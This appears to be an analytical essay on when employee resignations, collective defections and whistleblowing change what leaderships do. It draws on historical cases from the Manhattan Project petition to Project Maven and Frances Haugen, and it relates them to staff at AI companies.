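**Acts of dissent that involve personal sacrifice should spread furthest when current staff endorse them.** Resigning at great personal sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but the colleagues who remain can dismiss the person who left as an extremist, and they still don't know what their other colleagues think. Public endorsements from current staff, such as those Jacob Coxon received after leaving Anthropic, show that others inside share the view and make their agreement common knowledge. If the company does not punish the endorsers, other staff will also expect a smaller penalty for speaking out.

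Endorsements of a resignation should have the most effect when they come from people whom colleagues regard as moderate or loyal. They should have less effect where staff routinely criticize the company without risk, because an endorsement made without risk is weak evidence of how serious the problem is. The prediction would be wrong if resignations that no current staff endorsed led to as many further defections as endorsed resignations that involved the same personal sacrifice. A fair test would have to include resignations that led to no further defections.

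## When a defection changes the outcome

In June 2017, six of the twenty members of a US presidential advisory council on HIV/AIDS resigned together. Six months later, President Trump fired everyone who had stayed. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) also describes how, in March 2004, the leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign if President Bush renewed a warrantless surveillance programme that the department had found illegal. Bush changed the programme to comply with the law.

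Research on regimes, governments and organisations points to four conditions that make a defection more likely to change what a leadership does:

1. The defectors control something the leadership cannot quickly replace.
2. They act together.
3. An outside body can use what they bring.
4. The break comes when the leadership is already under strain.

The evidence for each condition comes mostly from a different body of research, so the list is a working hypothesis. The Justice Department met more of the conditions than the HIV council did.

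### Control of something hard to replace

A ruler who orders troops to clear a square has no time to recruit others if they refuse. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) tested how much such refusals matter, using data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to end a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a security-force defection only where there were "large-scale, systematic breakdowns" in carrying out orders. Across 94 nonviolent campaigns, such defections had a relative risk ratio of 46.5 for success compared with failure. Among violent campaigns, the effect was not statistically significant.

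Stephan and Chenoweth write that defections make success forty-six times more likely, but the ratio applies to the odds of success against failure, not the probability of success. If a campaign had a 50% chance of success without defections, a ratio of 46.5 would raise that chance to about 98%, roughly double.

Their other figures limit how large the effect can be. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and about 48% of the successful ones had no large-scale defections. Campaigns without such defections therefore succeeded at least a quarter of the time, so campaigns with them can have succeeded at most about four times as often. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the pair's 2011 book, gives a smaller figure, a 60% increase in the probability of success.

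The kind of change also depends on who defects. In data from 1970 to 2022, del Rio found that civilian defections more often pushed autocrats into democratic reforms, while military defections more often led to abrupt regime changes. AI companies have no soldiers, so the civilian result applies better to them.

A senior official can be easy to replace. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. The resignations did not stop the dismissal because it required only one official willing to sign the order.

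George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, had more leverage. When the White House planned lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information, he told reporters he would leave the day he was told he was not trusted. The White House quickly backed down, according to Brown University. A replacement could have run the State Department but probably would not have had his standing abroad.

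### Acting together

A leader who can cope with losing one official may not be able to cope with losing ten at once. Bork later told Congress he doubted that any of the department's senior officials would have stayed if he had refused too. Shapiro's (1976) review of Weisband and Franck's *Resignation in Protest* quotes him as saying that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both thought he should stay on if he dismissed Cox. The two men thus deliberately limited the damage from their own protest.

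Clark counts more than a hundred federal officials who left during Trump's first term in open disagreement with him, many of them in groups. But the clearest successes came from threats to resign. In January 2021, Justice Department appointees threatened to resign together if Trump fired the acting attorney general as part of a plan to overturn the election he had lost, and Trump dropped the plan. A leader can avoid threatened resignations by giving way, whereas officials who have already left have less to bargain with. When a threat works, the officials who objected also stay in their jobs.

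Del Río's *Economic crisis and democratization* complicates this condition. It draws on the careers of more than 28,000 politicians in 18 electoral autocracies. Economic crises improved the prospects for democracy when defections spread widely and the defectors coordinated with voters and with elites outside the ruling coalition. But when insiders left as an organised group, rulers seemed better able to contain the defection through co-optation and repression. Such a group may be easier to contain because it has leaders whom a ruler can buy off or arrest, and because planning the departure gives him time to discover it.

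Acting together should therefore mean that many people defect at about the same time and make compatible demands, whether or not they planned it. The Justice Department appointees did organise, but they were a small group who could agree quickly in private.

### An outside body that can use it

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines whistleblowing as a current or former member of an organisation disclosing illegal or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on the information. This became the standard definition, and it excludes complaints to people with no power to act.

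In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1995) proposed factors that affect whether whistleblowers get wrongdoing stopped. These include the credibility and power of the whistleblower, the person who receives the complaint and the wrongdoer, the strength of the evidence, and how much the organisation depends on the practice. A company can give up an illegal way of dumping waste more easily than it can give up its main product, which is discouraging for AI researchers who object to building more capable models. But Near and Miceli derived these factors largely from theory, and they described empirical research on what makes whistleblowers effective as "woefully absent".

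Legal protection alone may not help much. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* (1993) brought together three sets of studies, one of which compared US states with and without whistleblowing laws. Legal procedures did not seem to make organisations respond better, but procedures organisations designed themselves did. Organisations that set up such procedures may already have been more willing to listen. The finding is also about voluntary responses, and a regulator or court can compel an unwilling organisation to act.

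A CIA officer's complaint about Trump's 2019 phone call with the president of Ukraine led to Trump's impeachment but not his removal. The officer first took the complaint to a CIA lawyer, and the agency's general counsel then contacted the White House. One of the White House lawyers who looked into it had himself hidden the record of the call on a classified server. Fearing a cover-up, the officer approached a congressional staffer and hired a lawyer. He then gave an inspector general a seven-page summary, with the most sensitive material in a classified appendix, under a procedure designed to get such complaints to Congress. The House of Representatives impeached Trump, but the officer's evidence could not guarantee the votes needed to remove him, and the Senate acquitted him.

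Officials who resign also differ in whether they keep access to a body like this. Weisband and Franck studied twentieth-century resignations in the United States and Britain up to the early 1970s. They counted someone as a protester if the person criticised the government publicly, clearly and under their own name at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Shapiro reports their figures:

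| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

They concluded that in the United States "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy" (quoted in Davis 2017, *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*). They attributed the gap mainly to the British constitution. A British minister who resigns stays in Parliament, and so keeps a job, a platform and a vote in the body that can bring down the government. An American cabinet secretary who resigns has no seat in Congress to return to.

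Shapiro objected that the percentages don't show why people stayed out of office. A protester may have stayed out because the presidency changed hands, or because he no longer wanted a post. Protesters may also have already differed from quiet resigners, and Shapiro noted that many protesters had presidential ambitions. These are fair objections to treating the American gap purely as punishment.

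Protest resignations have since become easier to find in the United States. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists 72 officials who resigned in the early months of Trump's second term. Because the list gives a count rather than a share of all resignations, it cannot show whether the share has risen from 8.7%.

### Strain on the leadership

A leader in trouble has less time to replace people who leave. In January 2021 Trump had under three weeks left in office. With three years left, he could have replaced the appointees. Outsiders also pay more attention to an organisation already in difficulty. Clark cites the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, who advised officials in 2016 to wait for a specific abuse, because resigning over an illegal order would be far more powerful than resigning in anticipation of one.

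Strain also changes outcomes when no one defects. Poor short-term economic performance contributes to the fall of dictatorships, as Geddes notes, and it also makes insiders more likely to leave. Strain is therefore the hardest condition to test, because its effect is difficult to separate from the effect of defection.

### The Philippines and Mexico

Stephan and Chenoweth include the Philippines among their case studies of nonviolent success. By February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos had been president for twenty years and was seriously ill. The economy had shrunk sharply for two years, and he had just claimed victory in an election that many observers considered fraudulent. On February 22 the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, barricaded themselves in military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers.

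Loyal troops could have overrun the rebels. But the Catholic archbishop of Manila, Cardinal Jaime Sin, asked people over the radio to protect them, and hundreds of thousands filled the avenue outside the camps. The troops in Marcos's armoured column would not drive through the crowd. More units changed sides, including helicopter crews sent against the rebels. The United States urged Marcos to go, and he fled on February 25.

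This defection met all four conditions, though it did not begin purely as an act of conscience. Enrile and some younger officers had been planning a coup, and they defected when they learned that Marcos had discovered the plot. The crowd mattered as much as the soldiers, because attacking the rebels meant killing civilians in front of the international press.

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors had governed Mexico since 1929, and each president in effect chose the next. In 1987 Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former governor whose father had been a popular president, and Porfirio Muñoz Ledo, a former party chairman, led a group that wanted an open contest for the presidential nomination and opposed the austerity that followed the country's debt crisis. After President Miguel de la Madrid picked Carlos Salinas that October, Cárdenas ran against Salinas with the backing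 of several small parties.

On election night in July 1988, officials announced that the vote-counting computers had failed. The official result gave Salinas about half the vote and Cárdenas 31%. The ruling party was under severe strain, but it had kept the support of the army, the unions and most of its officials. The government also controlled the body that counted the votes, and Salinas took office even though millions of people had voted for the defectors.

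After the split, Mexico's PRI no longer had the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution alone, and Cárdenas and his allies founded a lasting left-wing party. Even so, an observer in 1989 would have judged the split a failure. By 1996 the country had an independent electoral authority, and the PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. Del Río Rodríguez lists Mexico among the dictatorships where defections were crucial to the regime's fall. That seems right, but a severe financial crisis also struck between 1988 and 2000, and the candidate who won in 2000 came from a different opposition party than Cárdenas's.

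### Symptom or cause

Insiders can often tell that a regime is failing before outsiders can, and they have good reason to leave before it falls. Defections could therefore precede collapses without causing them.

Suppose that 50 of 100 regimes are failing and 50 are secure, and that 80% of the failing regimes and 10% of the secure ones will fall. Defections occur in 60% of failing regimes and 10% of secure ones, but have no effect on whether a regime falls. Of the 35 regimes with defections, 70% will fall, compared with about 32% of the other 65. A researcher who could not observe which regimes were failing would conclude that defections more than doubled the risk.

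Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their study cannot establish causation. They included defections up to the end of a campaign, so some soldiers may have changed sides only once the result was clear. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Bravery or self-preservation?* reports similar suspicion of the Trump appointees who resigned over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol with less than two weeks left in their jobs. The Bulwark's *Precedents for This Week’s Cabinet Exodus* treats such an exodus as a sign that an administration is collapsing.

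Concessions by leaders who then stay in power are better evidence that defections change outcomes than collapses are. In March 2004, Bush changed the surveillance programme when he faced threatened resignations. He was not about to lose power, so general decline is a poor explanation for the change. But such cases are a biased sample, because journalists and historians seldom hear about threats that leaders ignored.

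The larger datasets also omit failures. Stephan and Chenoweth say the major limitation of their study is that it leaves out nonviolent campaigns crushed in their infancy. This could bias the result in either direction. If soldiers obeyed orders in those campaigns, including them would make defection look even more important. If some soldiers refused and their officers quickly suppressed them, including them would make defection look less important, provided that somebody recorded the attempt. But the definition of defection excludes mutinies that collapse before they become large-scale, as many probably do.

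Research on organisations has a similar gap. *A Word to the Wise*, by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, found that most employees who see wrongdoing do nothing about it, and that many believe, with good reason, that nothing would change if they did. If people speak up mainly when they expect to succeed, the recorded cases will overstate how well speaking up would work for those who stay silent.

### What departures leave behind

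A defection can also strengthen the leadership. Suppose eleven executives vote six to five to release a risky product. The critics can reverse the decision by persuading one colleague. If two of the critics resign in protest, the vote becomes six to three and the remaining critics must persuade two.

McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, argues that some rulers bring about this change deliberately by purging powerful allies. A purge angers the remaining allies and at first raises the danger of a coup. If the dictator survives that period, the members of his inner circle have less power, trust each other less and depend on him more. Stalin is McGovern's example. The argument relies partly on rulers who survived their purges and had long careers, so it may underestimate the risk of a successful coup. Still, when critics resign, a leader gets some of the benefits of a purge without looking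 ruthless. Cárdenas's departure likewise left Salinas with fewer opponents of his economic programme inside the party.

Failed defections can hurt people who took no part. Geddes points out that after a failed coup, governments tend to increase oversight of the armed forces and interfere with promotions, which weakens loyal officers too. A company might similarly tighten limits on who can see safety results.

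Whether a critic's departure matters depends on what the critic was achieving inside. Erica Newland, a Justice Department lawyer, stayed for a time under Trump because she thought she could make his orders less harmful by narrowing them. She later concluded that her changes had made the orders harder for courts to block, and that she and her colleagues should have withheld their work entirely. Bork, by contrast, made what Shapiro considers a vital contribution from inside. After dismissing Cox, he kept the prosecution going and appointed a new special prosecutor.

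### Scoring a defection

The table gives a test for each condition. A case scores one point for each condition it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

| Condition | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The leadership could not replace what the defectors withheld before it needed it | It could do so only with serious delay or cost | It could do so quickly |
| Acting together | A large share of the people able to do the work broke, or credibly threatened to, within about a month | Several people did, but most stayed | One person acted alone |
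| Outside body | Someone outside received what they brought and had the power to act on it | Someone received it but lacked power or good evidence | Nobody outside could use it |
| Strain | A crisis or deadline already pressed on the leadership | The leadership had problems, but none was urgent | The leadership was secure |

Strain counts only if it existed before the defection, because any large defection creates some. On this scale the Philippines scores four. Mexico in 1988 scores two, with a full point for strain and half points for acting together and for the outside body. The HIV council scores half a point, for acting together. The scorers already knew how each case ended, so they may have scored the successes too high. It would be fairer to score each case only on what was known on the day of the defection, and to record the result separately after one year and after ten.

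The conditions may not matter equally. The Justice Department's leaders won in 2004 without taking their dispute to Congress or the courts, so a group that controls enough of what the leadership needs may not need help from an outside body. A lone whistleblower who controls nothing the leadership needs depends almost completely on that help.

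## Scientists and corporate employees who broke ranks before AI

The Manhattan Project's scientists had expertise the US government could not get elsewhere, but most of those who objected to dropping the atomic bomb on Japan did so when it was nearly ready. Later dissenters usually had less to withhold, though some achieved more.

### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up its own attempt, and Rotblat asked to leave.

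Security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that parts of it were invented. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Holdren's *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)* describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the German threat had passed. His departure could hardly have started a cascade of defections, because his colleagues did not know it was a protest. Rotblat later said that many of them stayed to see whether the physics would work, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives, and others because they feared for their careers. He believed most had no moral qualms.

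The next objections came from the project's Chicago laboratory, where seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck wrote a report in June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement against a nuclear arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. The government's scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected the proposal. Franck's group also guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

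Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, then tried to reach President Truman directly. The first version of his petition, dated July 3, called on Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened it to win more support. The July 17 version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), would have allowed an attack if Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The change gained him only about ten more signatures in Chicago.

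Counts of the signatures vary. The published transcription of the July 17 petition lists 70 names, including Szilard's. Gest, who signed the petition at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, searched the government's file decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he reports finding 67 signatures from Chicago, 67 on the Oak Ridge version and 18 on another petition dated July 13, or about 152 in all.

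Secrecy limited how many Manhattan Project workers objected to the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that many didn't know they were building one, so they could not have objected. Military authorities stopped Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge, and Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos.

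Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he handed it over on July 19. It passed through three more people, including Groves, and reached the war secretary's office on August 1, while Truman was abroad. An assistant put it in the secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

Officials also had a poll of the Chicago scientists, in which 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, told him that these answers generally supported the existing plans. But in all, 72% wanted some kind of demonstration before full use. The scientists could not correct Nichols's reading in public because the subject was secret.

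The petition probably would not have worked even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy and a member of the committee that advised on using the bomb, opposed dropping it without warning. He got a meeting with Truman but did not change the plan. Truman later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. By then the scientists had nothing left to withhold, because the first test had taken place on July 16, the day before the date on the final petition.

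Their influence grew after the war, when they could speak publicly. Szilard helped lead a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Protesting hurt the careers of many junior signers. Few could keep working on weapons, and many could not get security clearance. The archives hold two lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often record when their jobs ended. The historian who transcribed the petition concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation, which seems likely, though neither list has a stated purpose.

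### General Electric's nuclear engineers

In February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in California. They were middle managers with long experience. Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had designed safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed the structures meant to contain radiation. They turned against the industry itself, unlike the eight engineers who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 and, as Brookings recounts, founded a competitor. The three announced they would campaign full time for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power.

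General Electric could replace the three managers, so their influence depended on who would listen to them. Congress soon listened. *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, a column by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, describes how the chairman of the committee on atomic energy, a longstanding supporter of the industry, invited them to testify that month. An engineer who had just resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was to appear with them.

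The three engineers were easier to challenge on credibility than on expertise. TIME's *The San Jose Three* reported that they offered no new arguments at their press conference, and that all three belonged to a foundation whose classes may have made them more alert to nuclear hazards. The company said they had never raised a broad concern with management, though the engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. Observers tend to discount people who would have objected anyway, and the company's reply encouraged them to see the engineers that way.

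Californians rejected Proposition 15 by two to one in June. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), the measure's opponents had $7 million to spend and its supporters $1 million. A week before the vote, the state legislature had passed three milder laws that let it block new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. These laws may have persuaded undecided voters that they didn't need the harsher measure. The waste law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1983, prevented new nuclear plants in California for decades. The initiative was already on its way to the ballot when the engineers resigned, so it's hard to say how much of this their resignations caused.

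Bridenbaugh's technical complaint had a clearer result. He believed that the designers of General Electric's Mark 1 reactor had not allowed for the forces on its containment structure if the reactor lost its coolant. According to Today, he said that some plants should have closed during the analysis, and that he left because the company and the utilities refused to close them. General Electric later reinforced the containments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued an order on the design in 1980.

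Five of the six reactors at Fukushima were Mark 1s, and after the 2011 disaster the press returned to his story. In ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011), he says he believes the flaws he found had been dealt with there. He told Today that the accident was not a direct result of the containment, although the design was less forgiving than some others. The accident therefore supports his warnings less clearly than the headlines implied.

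He also had not told the regulators anything entirely new. Memos described by the Center for Public Integrity show that the regulators had doubts about the design as early as 1972. They kept approving it, partly because rejecting it after licensing other plants would have caused great upheaval. They lacked a reason to act that outweighed that upheaval, and the public resignations of three respected engineers may have helped to supply one.

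### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against Soviet missiles popularly known as Star Wars. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to refuse its research money. The American Physical Society reproduces their pledge, which committed signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

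By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Physics Today reported that majorities in 59 departments had signed, along with several Nobel laureates. Kogut, one of the organisers, later gave a total of nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

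The boycott was unlikely to leave the SDI office short of researchers. In early 1986 university researchers sent it some 3,000 unsolicited proposals, and it could fund only about 300. Even if nine in ten applicants had joined the boycott, the office would still have spent its budget, though perhaps on weaker projects. Its chief scientist added that most of the signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an interest in saying so, but many of them would indeed never have been offered SDI money.

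David Parnas, a computer scientist, gave up more than the scientists who signed pledges. He resigned in June 1985 from a panel that advised the SDI office on software and paid him $1,000 a day. He argued that nobody could ever trust the system's software, because it would have to work the first time in a war that nobody could rehearse. His resignation gave outsiders a technical argument they could examine, which the thousands of pledges did not.

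The organisers also tried to influence Congress. According to the pledge, well-known universities would lend the programme legitimacy by taking part. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement in which scientists alternated between scientific and political argument.

Congress was already cutting the programme's budget before the campaign had produced any results. In May 1985 a House subcommittee approved $2.5 billion of the $3.7 billion Reagan had requested, a cut of 32%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in 'Star War' Funds Request*. For the 1987 budget, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts 'Star Wars' Funding* reports that a committee voted for $3.4 billion of a requested $4.8 billion, a cut of 29%. The comparison is rough because the committees were in different chambers, but it gives no sign that the pledge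 made Congress cut more deeply.

The programme's supporters thought the cuts were serious. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* that the programme had received only half of the $26 billion planned for its first five years. Yet in 1991 Congress gave it $4.15 billion, the most it had ever received, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* (1991). The Clinton administration turned away from space-based defences in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

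### Google and Project Maven

Google employees who opposed military work in 2018 succeeded much faster. The Pentagon had begun Project Maven the year before to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google was supplying some of the technology. After the press revealed this in March, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. Earlier that year, nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for more sensitive military contracts.

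In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and Bicheno's *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (2025) both trace those principles to the protest.

The signers were only about 5% of the workforce, but they included people with rare machine learning skills who could easily find jobs elsewhere, and Google needed to recruit more of them. The SDI office had ten applicants for every grant, whereas Google was competing with its rivals for the same few researchers. The company also had little to lose by giving way, since it reportedly stood to earn only about $9 million from Maven at first, in a year when its revenue exceeded $100 billion. The protest would have been a much harder test of employees' power if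 the contract had been worth a tenth of that revenue.

Google's staff had changed what their employer did, but other contractors took over its work for the Pentagon. In 2024 the data company Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for a Maven system.

Google returned to defence work in stages. In 2022 it was one of four companies that won shares of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Anyone planning another protest therefore had reason to expect a harsher response than in 2018.

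On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) report in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the company deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". A spokesperson referred them to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

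That July, the Pentagon awarded Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a service for about three million military and civilian staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model available. By the start of 2026, Google was supplying general-purpose AI to the whole department, a far larger role than the one its employees had protested. Employees of AI companies soon began signing letters about military use again.

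Google's promise lasted six years and eight months. It was only a company policy, so Google, which had made it under pressure, could withdraw it once the pressure had gone. By 2025 rivals were also selling AI to the military, which made it easier for Google to argue that abstaining would achieve nothing. A lasting win would have required something Google could not change alone, such as a law or a binding contract.

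### Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen

Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen no longer worked for their companies when they spoke out, so they could not withhold their work. Both gave information to outsiders with some power over their former employers.

Wigand was head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993. His severance pay and health insurance depended on his keeping its secrets. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including his former boss, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Wigand knew that people inside Brown & Williamson thought it was, and he said the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen nicotine's effect.

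Jeffrey Wigand recorded an interview with *60 Minutes* in August 1995. CBS held it back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for encouraging him to break his confidentiality agreement. In November he gave similar evidence in Mississippi's lawsuit to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, even though a Kentucky court had ordered him not to. The Wall Street Journal published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview the following week.

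Investigators working for the company had meanwhile assembled a 500-page dossier attacking Wigand's character. The Wall Street Journal checked its main allegations and found little support for many of them. Wigand's marriage broke down, and he became a schoolteacher on about a tenth of his old salary.

In March 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the large tobacco companies, broke with the others and settled with five states. In 1998 the biggest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the industry had deceived the public for decades. Wigand contributed to these outcomes, but the legal fight had started without him. Mississippi sued in May 1994, and that same month a university researcher received thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents, which a paralegal named Merrell Williams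 had copied. Wigand could explain what such documents meant and testify that they reflected what executives knew.

Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who worked on political misinformation. The company dissolved her team in December 2020, soon after the US presidential election, and she has said this convinced her that Facebook would not change on its own. Before leaving in May 2021, she photographed thousands of pages of internal research on her computer screen. She gave them to Congress, The Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors. She had a lawyer and savings from cryptocurrency, so she was better able to take the risk than many of her colleagues.

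The newspaper began publishing its stories in September 2021. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that journalists were misreading small studies and leaving out more positive answers. But within two weeks it paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children. In October Haugen identified herself on television and testified to the Senate.

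Lawmakers in both parties praised Haugen, but changing the law took much longer. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, though the government had been working on it since before Haugen left Facebook. More than 40 US states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in October 2023 over harm to young users.

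Haugen had more documents than Wigand and reached a worldwide audience in weeks. But Wigand spoke when states were already suing over claims his evidence could help prove. Much of the conduct Haugen revealed was legal, or at least no court had yet ruled it illegal. For the first two years, her audience was mainly legislators who agreed with her but could not pass a bill.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

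Famous whistleblowers give a poor idea of how wrongdoing usually comes to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) selected cases more systematically. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed dismissed, trivial and unsuitable cases, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each one to identify who first exposed it.

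Setting aside the cases that the company itself brought out left 152. The shares among outside detectors and employees were as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

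Financial analysts account for most of the rest. Employees were the largest single group, though they exposed only about one fraud in six. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to the most expensive frauds, the media's share rose to 24%. Their coding may understate the role of insiders, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist who got the credit. They also distinguish the first person to expose a fraud from those who added details later, so they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive known as the Enron whistleblower.

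Financial rewards made a considerable difference. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such claims are especially common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% of those in other industries. Employees who won False Claims Act cases received $46.7 million on average. Fraud could be easier to see from inside in health care, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for several differences between industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), an earlier version of the study, found that rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

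Most employees could expect no such reward. They withheld their names in 45% of the cases they exposed. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The researchers found no sign that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 made employees more likely to come forward, although they had only about two years of data after the change.

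Later evidence also suggests that rewards work. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate, according to Chicago Booth, that a reward programme Congress created in 2010 reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12–22%. But these programmes pay for evidence that someone broke particular laws. A researcher who thinks a company is legally building something too dangerous faces the same risks without the reward.

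### Scoring the six cases

The table below scores each group on the four conditions for a successful defection: control of something hard to replace, joint action, an outside body that can use what the defectors bring, and existing strain on the leadership. The scores reflect each group's position when it broke ranks. The two right-hand columns show whether the conduct the group objected to changed, whatever the reason.

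| Case | Control | Together | Outside body | Strain | Total | After one year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project petition, 1945 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1½ | No | No: an arms race followed |
| General Electric engineers, 1976 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 | Partly: state limits on new reactors | Partly: stronger containments |
| SDI pledge, 1986 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ | No | Partly: space-based plans dropped after the Cold War |
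| Project Maven, 2018 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1½ | Yes | No: Google reversed its policy in 2025 |
| Wigand, 1995 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Partly: Liggett settled | Yes: national settlement in 1998 |
| Haugen, 2021 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1½ | Partly: children's Instagram paused | Partly: new British law, state lawsuits |

The total scores are almost useless for telling success from failure, because four cases score one and a half, including the clearest failure and the quickest win. Adding up the points makes sense only if each condition contributes separately, but the conditions seem to work in combination. Maven's signers succeeded without a regulator or court because Google wanted to keep them, and Wigand succeeded without colleagues because state governments could use what he knew.

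Pressure on leaders is also a poor predictor of whether defectors will succeed. Truman's government was under extreme pressure in July 1945, which made it more determined to use the bomb. An approaching deadline helps defectors only if the leaders need something from them before then.

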